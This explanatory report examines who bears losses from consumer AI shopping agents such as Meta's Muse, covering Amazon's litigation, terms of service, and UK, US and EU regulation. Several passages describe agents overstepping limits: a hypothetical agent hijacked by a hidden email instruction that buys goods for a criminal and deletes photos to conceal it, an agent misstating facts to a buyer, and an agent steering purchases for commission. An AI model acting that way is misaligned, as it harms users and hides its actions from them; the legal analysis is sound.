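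Websites normally use a file called robots.txt, which lists programs by name, to tell automated visitors what they may read. The file works only if visitors cooperate, and Meta's agent Muse has no name that a site could list. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that Amazon's file bars 99 agents from the whole site, including three of Meta's but not Muse. Meta says that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", so Muse looks to a shop like an ordinary customer. Amazon therefore relied on its conditions of use, which bind the shopper and not Meta.

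### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has also used anti-hacking law to try to stop agents. It sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account, and won a temporary ban in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the ban on 4 August.

Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's machine. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users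 to criminal liability for helping Perplexity, which Congress was unlikely to have intended.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of danger weak. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert had been unable to fully reproduce the reported security risks. Only one of the examples in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The court wrote that an order against Comet would "impair consumer choice". Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had argued for this outcome in a brief described in the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

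The ruling is narrow. It leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms, and it doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does. It also may not protect Muse, whose browser runs on Meta's machines. Those machines communicate with the shop directly, and the court left open whether a company with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the shop.

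On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed part of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling does not mean that Perplexity broke the law.

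### Protection or a closed shop

A ban does protect customers from some harms. An agent that can't use Amazon can't order the wrong keyboard there, and a hijacked one can't read the customer's order history. A ban also doesn't require the customer's attention, and it works against agents that no app on her phone could stop. But it applies equally to careful and reckless agents, and she can't choose to accept the risk of using one.

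Amazon is also a competitor. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* notes that it offers its own shopping agents, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse, relayed by Constantin, is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity put the point more bluntly in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. A shopper might consider fewer advertisements a benefit. Amazon does apply some of the same standards to itself. It says that its agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

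A shop could protect its customers without banning agents. It could let an agent search and fill the basket but require the customer to place the order, or it could refuse to ship an agent's purchase to a new address. The shop would have to enforce either rule on its own servers, where a hijacked agent couldn't switch it off.

A shop can apply such rules only if it knows that an agent is present. But that knowledge also makes it easy to ban agents completely, so builders are unlikely to identify their agents voluntarily. According to the Ninth Circuit, the core of the Amazon dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send the label that would have shown Amazon that an agent was active. Proposals to give agents a legal right of access are meant to remove the threat of a ban. For now, the customer carries most of the risk, because the shop can suspend her account.

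## Who bears the loss when an agent acts wrongly

An agent's mistake raises three separate questions: who caused the harm, whether the transaction binds the user, and whether anyone owes compensation. Suppose the user in Leeds asks for a ticket for next Friday and her agent books the wrong Friday. The model's misreading may have caused the mistake, but she may still owe the rail company the fare, and the builder may have to reimburse her.

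If a product's terms make the user "responsible" for her agent, that might mean that she must honour the bookings it makes, that she must compensate a stranger it harms, or that she cannot claim against the builder. Making her honour the bookings is often fair to a rail company that received what looked like an ordinary order. Barring her claim against the builder needs a separate justification, because it protects the builder rather than the rail company.

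### From approving access to paying for mistakes

The usual argument for making the user pay is that she chose the agent knowing that agents make mistakes, controlled what it could access, and could have foreseen and easily prevented the kind of harm that followed. On this view, someone who takes such a risk should bear the loss, just as someone who lends her car to a careless friend can't expect the manufacturer to pay for repairs.

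Sometimes this whole argument holds. A user who reads "£74, non-refundable, Friday 11 December" and taps yes has made nearly the same decision as if she had bought the ticket herself. In other cases the argument fails from its first step, which is that the user made an informed choice.

Britain's consumer-law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), wrote in its statement on Muse's British launch that suppliers of agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and what can go wrong. The builder has test results and complaints, while the user has a general warning that mistakes happen. Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* reports that Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, sees a risk that people with a limited grasp of the technology will not realise the full consequences of their instructions. Meta declined the FCA's suggestion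 to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox before the launch. There may have been too little time, since Media Drum World reports that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before.

Users also don't choose every connection individually. Meta links Facebook, Instagram and Threads to Muse automatically if the user keeps them in the same Accounts Centre. The product may also change after a user agrees to it. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that an update can give an agent new data, new actions or less human oversight. A user's consent in November is poor evidence that she accepted a power the builder added the following March.

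The user also has less control than it appears, because people asked to approve every action in Yan's experiment still let much of the overreach through. Meta promises British users that "each yes covers only what you approved", which helps the user because her approval then cannot make her responsible for anything else the agent does. Matt Robb had allowed Muse to send messages, but it is much harder to show that he had allowed it to tell a buyer he was at home.

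Anyone can foresee that an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing, so the foreseeability of such mistakes cannot alone decide who pays. But hardly any user would foresee that letting an agent read her notifications exposes her Signal messages. The builder can better predict particular failures because it sees them across millions of accounts.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a comparison. A person is careless if she skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

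*B* < *P* × *L*.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to take precautions.

Suppose a million people use an agent whose approval requests leave out an important detail, such as a keyboard's layout, and each year this causes one user in a thousand to buy a useless £100 item. The expected yearly loss is 10p per user, or £100,000 in total. The builder could add the missing detail for £20,000. Without that fix, each user would have to spend a minute researching each of perhaps 50 purchases a year to avoid the loss. With time valued at £10 an hour, that comes to about £8.33 per user, or more than £8 million in total. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of faults that one software change would fix for everybody.

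The result reverses when only the user has the relevant information. If her meeting has moved from Friday to Thursday, she can tell the agent in seconds, but the builder could never discover the change through testing. Her approval is therefore a good reason to hold her responsible for mistakes in what she asked for or clearly saw, but a poor one for product defects, hidden attacks, and approval requests that left out what she needed to know.

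### The best case for builders and platforms

A builder can reply that it should not have to cover every purchase a customer regrets, because it cannot know whether she would mind a later train or a different brand. If it paid whenever she said the agent had misunderstood, she would have less reason to check the agent's work, and dishonest customers could claim refunds from the builder for purchases the shop would not take back. The evidence would often be in private conversations, which Meta's planned Confidential VM, for example, would prevent the builder from reading. Careful users might then pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones.

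Meta can also point out that it gives people tools to watch and stop the agent. It holds that the user tells Muse what to do and reviews its output.

This is a good argument against making the builder pay for every bad outcome, but a weaker one against making it pay for losses caused by its own carelessness, which would cost much less. Meta's advertising also makes it harder to blame the user for relying on Muse. At the American launch, Meta claimed privacy, safety and security protections "that no other agent provides". In Britain, the CMA expects an agent's terms to match its marketing, and says they "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies".

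Platforms have a simpler argument for making the customer bear the loss. The rail company did not choose her agent, cannot inspect it, and may be unable to tell it from her. If customers could cancel any order by blaming their software, the company could never safely treat a seat as sold. The terms of service of Unity, which makes software for building video games, hold a customer responsible for any AI agent that uses her account and treat the agent's breach of the terms as her own.

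The platform's argument justifies holding her to the booking, but it doesn't justify excusing the builder from paying for the mistake, because the rail company gets its fare whichever of them ends up paying.

### Consumer terms and business terms

The bluntest clause is in the terms of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and talk to each other. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* quotes the terms as making users "solely responsible" for their agents and for anything the agents do or fail to do. Moltbook previously had five short rules, which described agents as responsible for what they posted and expected humans to monitor them. It replaced them with the formal terms within days of Meta buying it in March 2026. Digital Today cites a Business Insider report of 16 March for the timing of the change.

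On Moltbook, though, Meta runs the platform and users bring agents from elsewhere, such as OpenClaw. The clause writes the platform's argument into a contract. It doesn't release the company that built the user's agent, which is not a party to that contract. The same clause in the terms for Muse would go much further, because it would make users responsible for faults in Meta's own product.

| Terms | Who accepts them | Effect |
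|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, since March 2026 | People who bring agents to the site | The user alone answers for her agent |
| Muse, in Britain | Private users | Meta must use "reasonable skill and care", but warns that actions may not be completed as intended |
| ChatGPT, version of December 2024 | Private users in the US | OpenAI supplies the service "as is" and limits its liability to $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is more |
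| Claude, version of 2025 | Private users in the US | The user is responsible for Claude's actions; Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is more |
| Meta's revised Commercial Terms, on hold | Businesses | The business answers for AI errors |

OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes revise their terms, so a user in a dispute needs the version in force when the loss occurred. The liability caps matter most for large losses. A $100 cap would cover a cheap train ticket but only a small part of a non-refundable holiday. To recover even that amount, the user would still have to show that the company was liable.

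The last row has caused some confusion. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) reported that the new terms would make customers entirely responsible for AI errors from 30 October. The terms cover business pages, advertising accounts and similar uses, but not personal profiles. Meta paused them on 28 October, according to Society for Computers & Law's *CMA investigates Meta’s commercial terms*. Two days later, the CMA (2026) opened a competition investigation into the terms, separate from its work on Muse.

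A person's legal status depends more on what she is doing than on which account she uses. British law treats her as a consumer if she acts wholly or mainly outside any trade or business. Someone who sells her old keyboard through an agent qualifies, but someone who runs a second-hand electronics shop through the same agent probably doesn't.

### What British law adds to the terms

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader who supplies a service to a consumer must perform it with reasonable care and skill. The trader can't exclude this duty in the contract. It can limit its liability, but not to less than the price of the service, and the limit must be fair. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer, and an unfair term does not bind her. If a term has two possible meanings, the court applies the one that favours the consumer.

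The CMA reported that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussions, but did not name the clauses. According to a WIRED report relayed by Media Drum World, Meta's British terms now require it to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. This wording closely follows the duty in the 2015 Act, so Meta gave up less than it might seem. The wording still helps users, because someone who reads that everything is her responsibility may never complain. It also makes it harder for Meta to argue that the duty does not cover a free service.

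Reasonable care is a standard for how the trader works, not a guarantee of a good result. A careful builder can release an agent that occasionally misreads a date. To win, the user would have to show more than the mistake itself, for example that the builder knew its approval requests omitted the travel date and didn't fix them. Her main evidence would be the record of what the agent showed her. The warning that actions may go wrong cannot remove the duty of care, but it makes it harder for her to claim she expected perfection.

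The CMA can act without waiting for her to sue. Since 6 April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself whether a firm has broken certain consumer laws, including those on unfair terms, and fine it, according to a note on the OECD's site. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that between April and mid-October 2026 the CMA ordered over £2.3 million in redress and imposed fines of over £11.8 million. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told LBC that it now needs to examine how Muse works in practice (*Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*). To recover the cost of a single £74 ticket, though, a user would normally have to persuade the builder to pay or bring a small claim, which in England and Wales can be for up to £10,000.

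### Contracts made by software in the United States

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract without human review. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article from the law firm Dickinson Wright, concludes that if your agent places an order, "that is probably your agreement". A federal statute on electronic signatures also requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. An order that follows the user's instructions normally meets this requirement, but an order from a hijacked agent may not.

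Agency law, which governs people who act for others, may offer her little. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This can leave her worse off than if she had hired a human assistant. An employer can sometimes escape a purchase that an assistant made against instructions, unless the shop had good reason to think the assistant had authority. She may not have that way out, because a tool has no authority to exceed. According to Mondaq, courts may still ask about authority, and about whether the user accepted the purchase afterwards. If they do, keeping the goods would count against her.

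The same Act contains a correction rule, but it was written for mistakes people make themselves, not mistakes their agents make. An individual can cancel the effect of an error she made while dealing with another party's automated system if that system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

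The rule covers a woman who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website that has no confirmation page. If she asks her own agent for 10 and it orders 100, she made no error in dealing with the shop. She could argue that her request was the error, but she made it to her own agent, and the rule concerns the shop's system. Most checkouts also show a summary before payment, which satisfies the rule even if only an agent reads it.

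The buyer may still rely on the general law of mistake, which can release her if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. This law is hard to apply to automated systems. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that computers had made at about 250 times the market price. It asked what the programmer knew when writing the software, and held that the trades were binding. That test suits fixed code, but nobody knows how a court would apply it when the shop and the buyer both use language models, whose makers cannot predict individual orders.

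Officials and legislators have proposed shifting more responsibility to builders, but none of these proposals is law yet. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, suggested on 25 September that developers who instruct agents would be liable for the harm those agents do. He was speaking at a conference about incidents in which developers' test agents had broken into other organisations' systems, as The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports. He reasoned that nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. A builder could use the same reasoning against a consumer, because the consumer also tells the agent what to do.

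The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, could make builders of AI agents, and businesses that run them, civilly and criminally liable if the agents hack something. The proposal may not help people whose agents make ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong ticket.

### Product liability and purely financial losses

Product liability lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness or relying on a contract. Terms of service are a weaker defence against such claims. At a banking event, a senior New York state enforcement lawyer warned that terms might not fully shield an agent's makers if the agent mishandles users' money, and named product liability as one possible route for consumers (Jon Hill, Law360, 2026). This was the lawyer's opinion, and Hill quotes no court ruling.

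American courts have begun to accept that AI can be a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed. But that case concerned a teenager's death, and most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. A consumer whose agent drained her savings would have to get around that rule, which makes the New York lawyer's suggestion harder to apply than it sounds.

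The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive confirms that software, including AI, is a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes these excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that is likely. The maker can't exclude its liability by contract.

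The limits lie in what a person can recover:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless she uses it only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless she uses it for professional purposes

The directive does not cover purely financial loss. A user could therefore claim for family photographs that a defective agent erased, but not for a wasted fare. She could not claim for the photographs if she could restore them from the recycle bin at no cost. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so a person who hosts such an agent herself may have no maker to sue.

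The directive does not apply in Britain. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes similar liability for defective goods, but it is unclear whether an agent supplied over the internet counts as goods.

### A misread instruction

On Tuesday 8 December, the user in Leeds asks for a return ticket to London "next Friday" for no more than £80. She means the 18th. The agent books a non-refundable ticket for the 11th at £74.

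She helped cause the mistake, since people use "next Friday" for both dates. In Britain, she is almost certainly bound to the rail company, because a court would ask what the company could reasonably understand from the order. The result would probably be the same in the United States, and the correction rule wouldn't help her.

Her claim against the builder depends on what the approval request showed her. If it gave the date, the builder has a strong defence. Media Drum World warns that a user who taps yes on a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake was not hers. If the request showed only "return to London, £74", she could argue that a reasonably careful builder would display the date of every ticket it asks people to approve. Comparing the costs of preventing the mistake supports her, because the builder could add the date for everyone at once.

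Her case would be stronger still if she had written "18 December" and the agent had booked the 11th without asking, because her instruction would have been clear and she would have had no chance to catch the error. Even so, one failure would not prove that the builder was careless. Similar complaints from other customers would be much better evidence, and the builder holds them.

### A hijacked agent

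A hidden instruction in an email makes a user's agent order a £300 phone from a real shop for delivery to a criminal. The agent then deletes a folder of her family photographs to hide what it did.

The criminal caused both losses and owes her compensation, but she will probably never find him. It is an open question whether the order binds her. If a thief had used her stolen password, the order would not be hers, but the shop can argue that software she chose placed this one from her account. Her case would be stronger if the new delivery address should have made the shop suspicious. In the meantime, she might get the money back under bank and card rules.

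The argument that the user should bear the loss because she approved the action mostly does not apply between her and the builder. She could not see the instruction, did not approve what followed, and could have prevented it only by keeping the agent out of her email. The builder knew that such attacks happen, and even if it warned her, the warning gave her no other way to stop one.

A successful attack on an agent doesn't prove that its builder was careless, because no builder can stop every attack. A court could compare the product with its rivals. A gap as large as the one between Muse Spark and Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's July benchmark would suggest that better defences were available, but a test of the models alone would not settle whether the builder was careless.

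Under the EU directive, she could claim for the photographs, because they were private data that the agent destroyed, but not for the £300. A criminal's part in the damage does not reduce the maker's liability if the product was also defective. A court could reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage, for example if she had ignored an urgent security update.

If the agent also sent the criminal's message to her friends, they would not be bound by terms they never accepted. According to Mondaq, contracts cannot remove the basic duties that tort law imposes towards people outside the contract. Her friends could claim against the builder or her, but in most cases they would have to prove carelessness.

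### False information from a shop's own agent

In the third case, the agent works for the seller. A shop's chat assistant tells the user that a keyboard has a British layout, but it arrives with a French one.

A retailer is responsible if its AI agent breaches consumer law, even if another company designed the agent, according to Downes's summary of the CMA's March 2026 guidance. The retailer risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA also suggests that people with suitable experience regularly check what such agents tell customers about returns. The FCA takes a similar approach to banks and other firms it regulates. The Legal 500 reports that these firms must still meet their own obligations when they rely on an outside provider.

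The buyer also has the right to reject the keyboard and get her money back, because goods must match their description. If the assistant had misdescribed a service, such as the terms of a flight, and she had relied on its statement, that statement could become part of the contract.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind UK or US courts, though Dickinson Wright expects US courts to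 agree.

A consumer often has to answer to outsiders for Muse, as an airline does for its chatbot, because her agent's orders bind her. But the comparison gives the builder less reason to leave the loss with her. The airline chose to put the chatbot in front of its customers, could test it first, and could bargain with its supplier over who would pay for errors, while the consumer accepted standard terms and used Muse on her real accounts from the start.

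Both situations can occur in the same purchase. If her own agent asks the shop's assistant about the layout and then buys the keyboard, it is possible that no human read the false answer. The shop should still have to supply goods that match its description, but a claim that depends on what persuaded the buyer becomes harder to prove. It would help her if her agent had kept a copy of the exchange. Downes adds a case on which the CMA's guidance is less clear, in which an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, working for neither the shop nor its supplier, sends the buyer to a fraudulent retailer.

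## Duties suppliers owe users before anything goes wrong

The law can require suppliers to make mistakes less likely, as well as to compensate users for losses. Preventive duties protect all of a supplier's customers, and nobody has to prove a loss. This helps users who may not think compensation worth claiming, such as someone with a £74 ticket for the wrong Friday.

Regulators and legislators are discussing three of them for AI agents:

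- **The duty to inform:** the supplier tells the user what the agent can access and do, what may go wrong, and who else pays the supplier.
- **Protection by default:** the supplier builds in safeguards and switches them on, so that a user who never opens the settings still gets them.
- **The duty of loyalty:** the supplier acts in the user's interest when it conflicts with its own.

A supplier can meet one duty to users and still fail another. Suppose the builder of an agent that buys train tickets tells a user that the agent stays logged in to her rail account. That informs her, but if she didn't read the notice, only a default that logs the agent out after each task would protect her. Neither measure stops the agent from favouring a ticket seller that pays the builder commission.

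| Duty | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Law, with regulators' expectations about how to apply it to agents | Law | Law against deceptive practices; a draft bill would add more |
| Protect by default | Law for personal data; mostly expectation for other harms | Law for personal data | Draft bill |
| Loyalty | No general duty; regulated financial firms have a weaker one | No general duty | Draft bill |

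### How British regulators prepared for Muse

Four British regulators coordinate their work on AI through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They are the CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commission's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The forum has no enforcement powers, so any penalty must come from a member.

On 30 October, the DRCF's joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explained how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November, eight days before Muse's British launch, the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers. According to The Legal 500's summary, the regulators expect firms to contact them early, meet the applicable requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements.

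These expectations differ in legal force. A firm must obey the law whether or not a regulator writes a letter about it. Regulators only ask firms to contact them early, and a firm that launches without doing so commits no offence by that alone.

### Information and defaults

The ICO's main demand at the launch was privacy by design and default. Malcolm (2026), one of its executive directors, wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that suppliers must be able to show continuing compliance with data protection law and reduce risks to the wider public as well as to users. Article 25 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) already makes privacy by design and default a legal duty. By default, a company may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The ICO can fine a company that breaches this duty up to £8.7 million or 2% of its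 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This rule is directly relevant to the Android set-up that let Muse read Signal messages through notifications. If a British user asked for an assistant to manage her calendar, the builder would have to explain why the assistant needed notifications from every app on her phone. Her consent might not be enough, because the messages also contain her sister's personal data.

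However, Article 25 covers only personal data. An agent that buys non-refundable tickets without asking might use only the data the purchase needs. For protection against that kind of default, a British consumer has to rely on the supplier's duty of reasonable care and on the regulators' expectations.

Surveys suggest that a cautious default would suit most people. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the DRCF's *Consumer Interest and AI* report cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Americans were similarly reluctant in The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, where only 9% of 2,000 adults who already used AI for shopping would let it buy gifts within a budget without reviewing each one. In another survey that the DRCF cites, 60% said they would stop using a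 shopping agent after one mistake. That is weaker evidence, because people often forgive a useful product more readily than they predict.

Suppliers' duty to inform people is clearer than how they should do it. An agent may take data from a screenshot, pass it to another agent and then send an email, and it may take different steps the next time. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO questions whether one general explanation before a task begins is enough. The ICO suggests that suppliers may have to add prompts, notifications and approval steps during the task, even if these cause friction.

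In Yan's experiment, people approved much of the overreach they were asked about, which is a reason to doubt that more prompts would help much. A supplier could therefore meet a duty to inform users and still leave them almost as exposed as before. The DRCF seems to recognise this. According to the law firm Wiggin, the DRCF considers consumers unlikely to manage AI's risks adequately by themselves because the technology is complex, opaque and fast, and it has asked whether informed consent is the right way to protect them.

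The ICO and the CMA advise consumers to start with the most limited mode, connect few accounts, check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and learn how to edit or delete what the agent remembers. This advice is sensible, but users can follow it only where the builder has provided the necessary settings. Users of dots, for example, cannot delete individual memories.

The ICO ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November and plans to publish more precise guidance in spring 2027. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions should follow. The ICO has already indicated that a supplier should choose an agent's degree of autonomy deliberately and match the safeguards to the harm the agent could do with personal data.

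### Meta's voluntary reporting

Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO that will run as Muse develops. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, told LBC that this would let the regulator scrutinise the technology. The arrangement could give the ICO evidence that only Meta would otherwise hold.

Users cannot judge Meta's promise to report incidents without knowing which incidents it covers and how soon Meta has to report them. Because the promise is voluntary, the ICO has little to enforce if a report is late or incomplete, though it can order a company to hand over information or submit to an audit. In October the ICO said it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent agent testing and deployment, and warned that an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance.

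### The FCA looks at what the agent does

Whether financial regulation applies to a company depends on what its agent does for the customer, so calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it. The FCA's guidance of 24 November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), is for technology firms and social media platforms as well as banks. According to The Paypers, activities that may need FCA authorisation include payment services, financial advice, financial promotions and credit broking.

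The FCA named no company, but CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* notes that the guidance coincided with Muse's launch and that Meta says Muse can renew car insurance. In Britain, arranging insurance for someone is generally a regulated activity, while merely providing a means of communication is not. Muse is probably outside the rules if it reminds a user that her policy is about to expire, but the argument for regulation is much stronger if it compares policies, picks one and buys it.

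Authorisation matters to users because it brings other protections. Under the Consumer Duty, authorised firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. Customers can also take many complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service without paying. A firm that needs authorisation but operates without it normally commits a criminal offence.

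An agent that only gives general information can influence what people do with their savings while remaining outside the rules. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the boundary of those rules may eventually have to move, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He was not yet asking for new powers and said the boundary was a question for Parliament. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports that the FCA will review the boundary within three to six months of the Mills Review's report, published in July.

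The FCA has also begun to describe good practice. In its view, agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

### How an update can change the rules

The rules depend on what an agent does, so new rules can apply when it starts doing something new, even if its name and contract stay the same. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about products that gain the ability to arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions. The Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that explains household spending and later starts to recommend loans.

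| Before the update | After the update | What may now apply |
|---|---|---|
| Explains her spending | Recommends a loan and helps her apply | Credit broking rules and FCA authorisation |
| Reads her calendar | Reads her inbox | A new or revised data protection assessment, which has to consider her correspondents |
| Searches one shop | Gathers results from many websites | Duties on search services to reduce illegal content, including fraud |
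| Asks before each purchase | Buys without asking | A fresh check against consumer law, and against payment rules if it handles the money |

The law firm Ashurst, which gives the search example, warns that such an agent could count as a search engine. Britain's Online Safety Act would then require its provider to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content.

The Legal 500 advises companies that connect an outside agent to their systems to negotiate terms for updates. A retailer might let the agent check the status of an order but insist on approving any feature that requests refunds. Its contract can require advance notice and testing, and give it the right to suspend the feature. An individual subscriber can't negotiate these terms and may learn about a new feature only from a release note, if at all. The closest equivalent for her would be to have each new feature off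 until she turns it on. The regulators expect firms to reassess their products after changes, which supports such a default but does not specifically require it.

### The joint test that Meta declined

Joining the FCA's sandbox is voluntary, so Meta broke no rule when it reportedly declined to test Muse there before the launch. The refusal also doesn't show that Muse is unsafe. Meta says it has engaged constructively with the authorities. Planning the test would probably have delayed the launch until after the Christmas shopping season.

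The refusal deprived the FCA of evidence. According to Realtid, it had wanted to see how Muse behaves with ordinary consumers and what risks arise when Muse makes purchases. In a sandbox, the tester can limit the number of customers and the money at stake, and can repeat a purchase that went wrong. Now the FCA has to learn from complaints, from whatever Meta tells it and from watching the product live, as Media Drum World describes it.

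The case also shows that an expectation of early contact is weak when the firm chooses the date. If Parliament wanted such tests before every launch, it would have to require them. That would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and the delay would be harder on a small builder than on Meta. A narrower requirement might cover only agents that spend money or arrange credit for large numbers of people.

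### European law and the Global Privacy Assembly

The European Union has no special law for consumer agents, but several general laws apply to them. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, contains the same duty of data protection by default as the British version. The company that supplies an agent has duties under the GDPR towards the people whose emails the agent reads, even if the user is exempt because they use the agent for purely private purposes.

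Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This does little for someone who installed the agent herself, but it could help the people her agent writes to. A buyer in Paris who received "Yep, I'm here!" from a seller's agent would have a good argument that she should have been told she was dealing with AI.

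Since February 2025 the Act has also banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A few euros lost to a manipulative shopping agent would probably not count as significant harm. The Act's most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether a person can repay a loan, so they do not cover most shopping and travel agents.

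Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required traders that show search results to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a higher place in them. It is less certain how this rule applies to an agent that buys one item without showing a list.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act might close some of these gaps. The European Commission consulted on it between July and October 2025, on topics including manipulative design and unfair personalisation, and planned to publish a proposal in the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so for now it gives users no rights.

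The Global Privacy Assembly, a group of more than 130 data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on protecting privacy in agentic AI the same week Muse launched in Britain. Malcolm writes that the ICO co-sponsored it. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind companies or governments, but they may influence how its members apply their own laws.

### A shopping agent with one paying shop

Most of these laws cover how a supplier handles data or what it tells its customers. They leave a difficult case unresolved, in which the data is safe and the description is accurate, but the agent works partly for someone other than the user.

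Suppose a user asks her agent for a particular keyboard with a British layout. Shop A sells it for £52 and pays the agent's builder 8% commission, which comes to £4.16. Shop B sells the same keyboard for £49, on the same delivery and return terms, and pays the builder nothing. If the agent gives the builder's income a weight *w* relative to the user's money, it will choose shop A whenever

*w* × £4.16 > £52 − £49,

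that is, whenever *w* is above about 0.72. A loyal agent sets *w* to zero and chooses shop B. Over a million such sales, choosing shop A would cost users £3 million and earn the builder £4.16 million, although no single user would lose enough to complain about. These figures are invented, and there is no evidence that Muse steers its users in this way.

Disclosure would help some users. The DRCF's members want firms to consider how they disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, and British consumer law already prohibits misleading omissions. In the Zeta survey, 58% said they would trust a recommendation less if they learned that a brand had paid for it. But a duty to disclose can achieve less as agents do more unattended. A user who has told her agent to buy anything under £60 without asking may never see the disclosure.

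Protection by default doesn't solve the problem either, because the purchase is secure. Only a duty of loyalty directly forbids the agent to spend £3 of the user's money to earn its builder £4.16.

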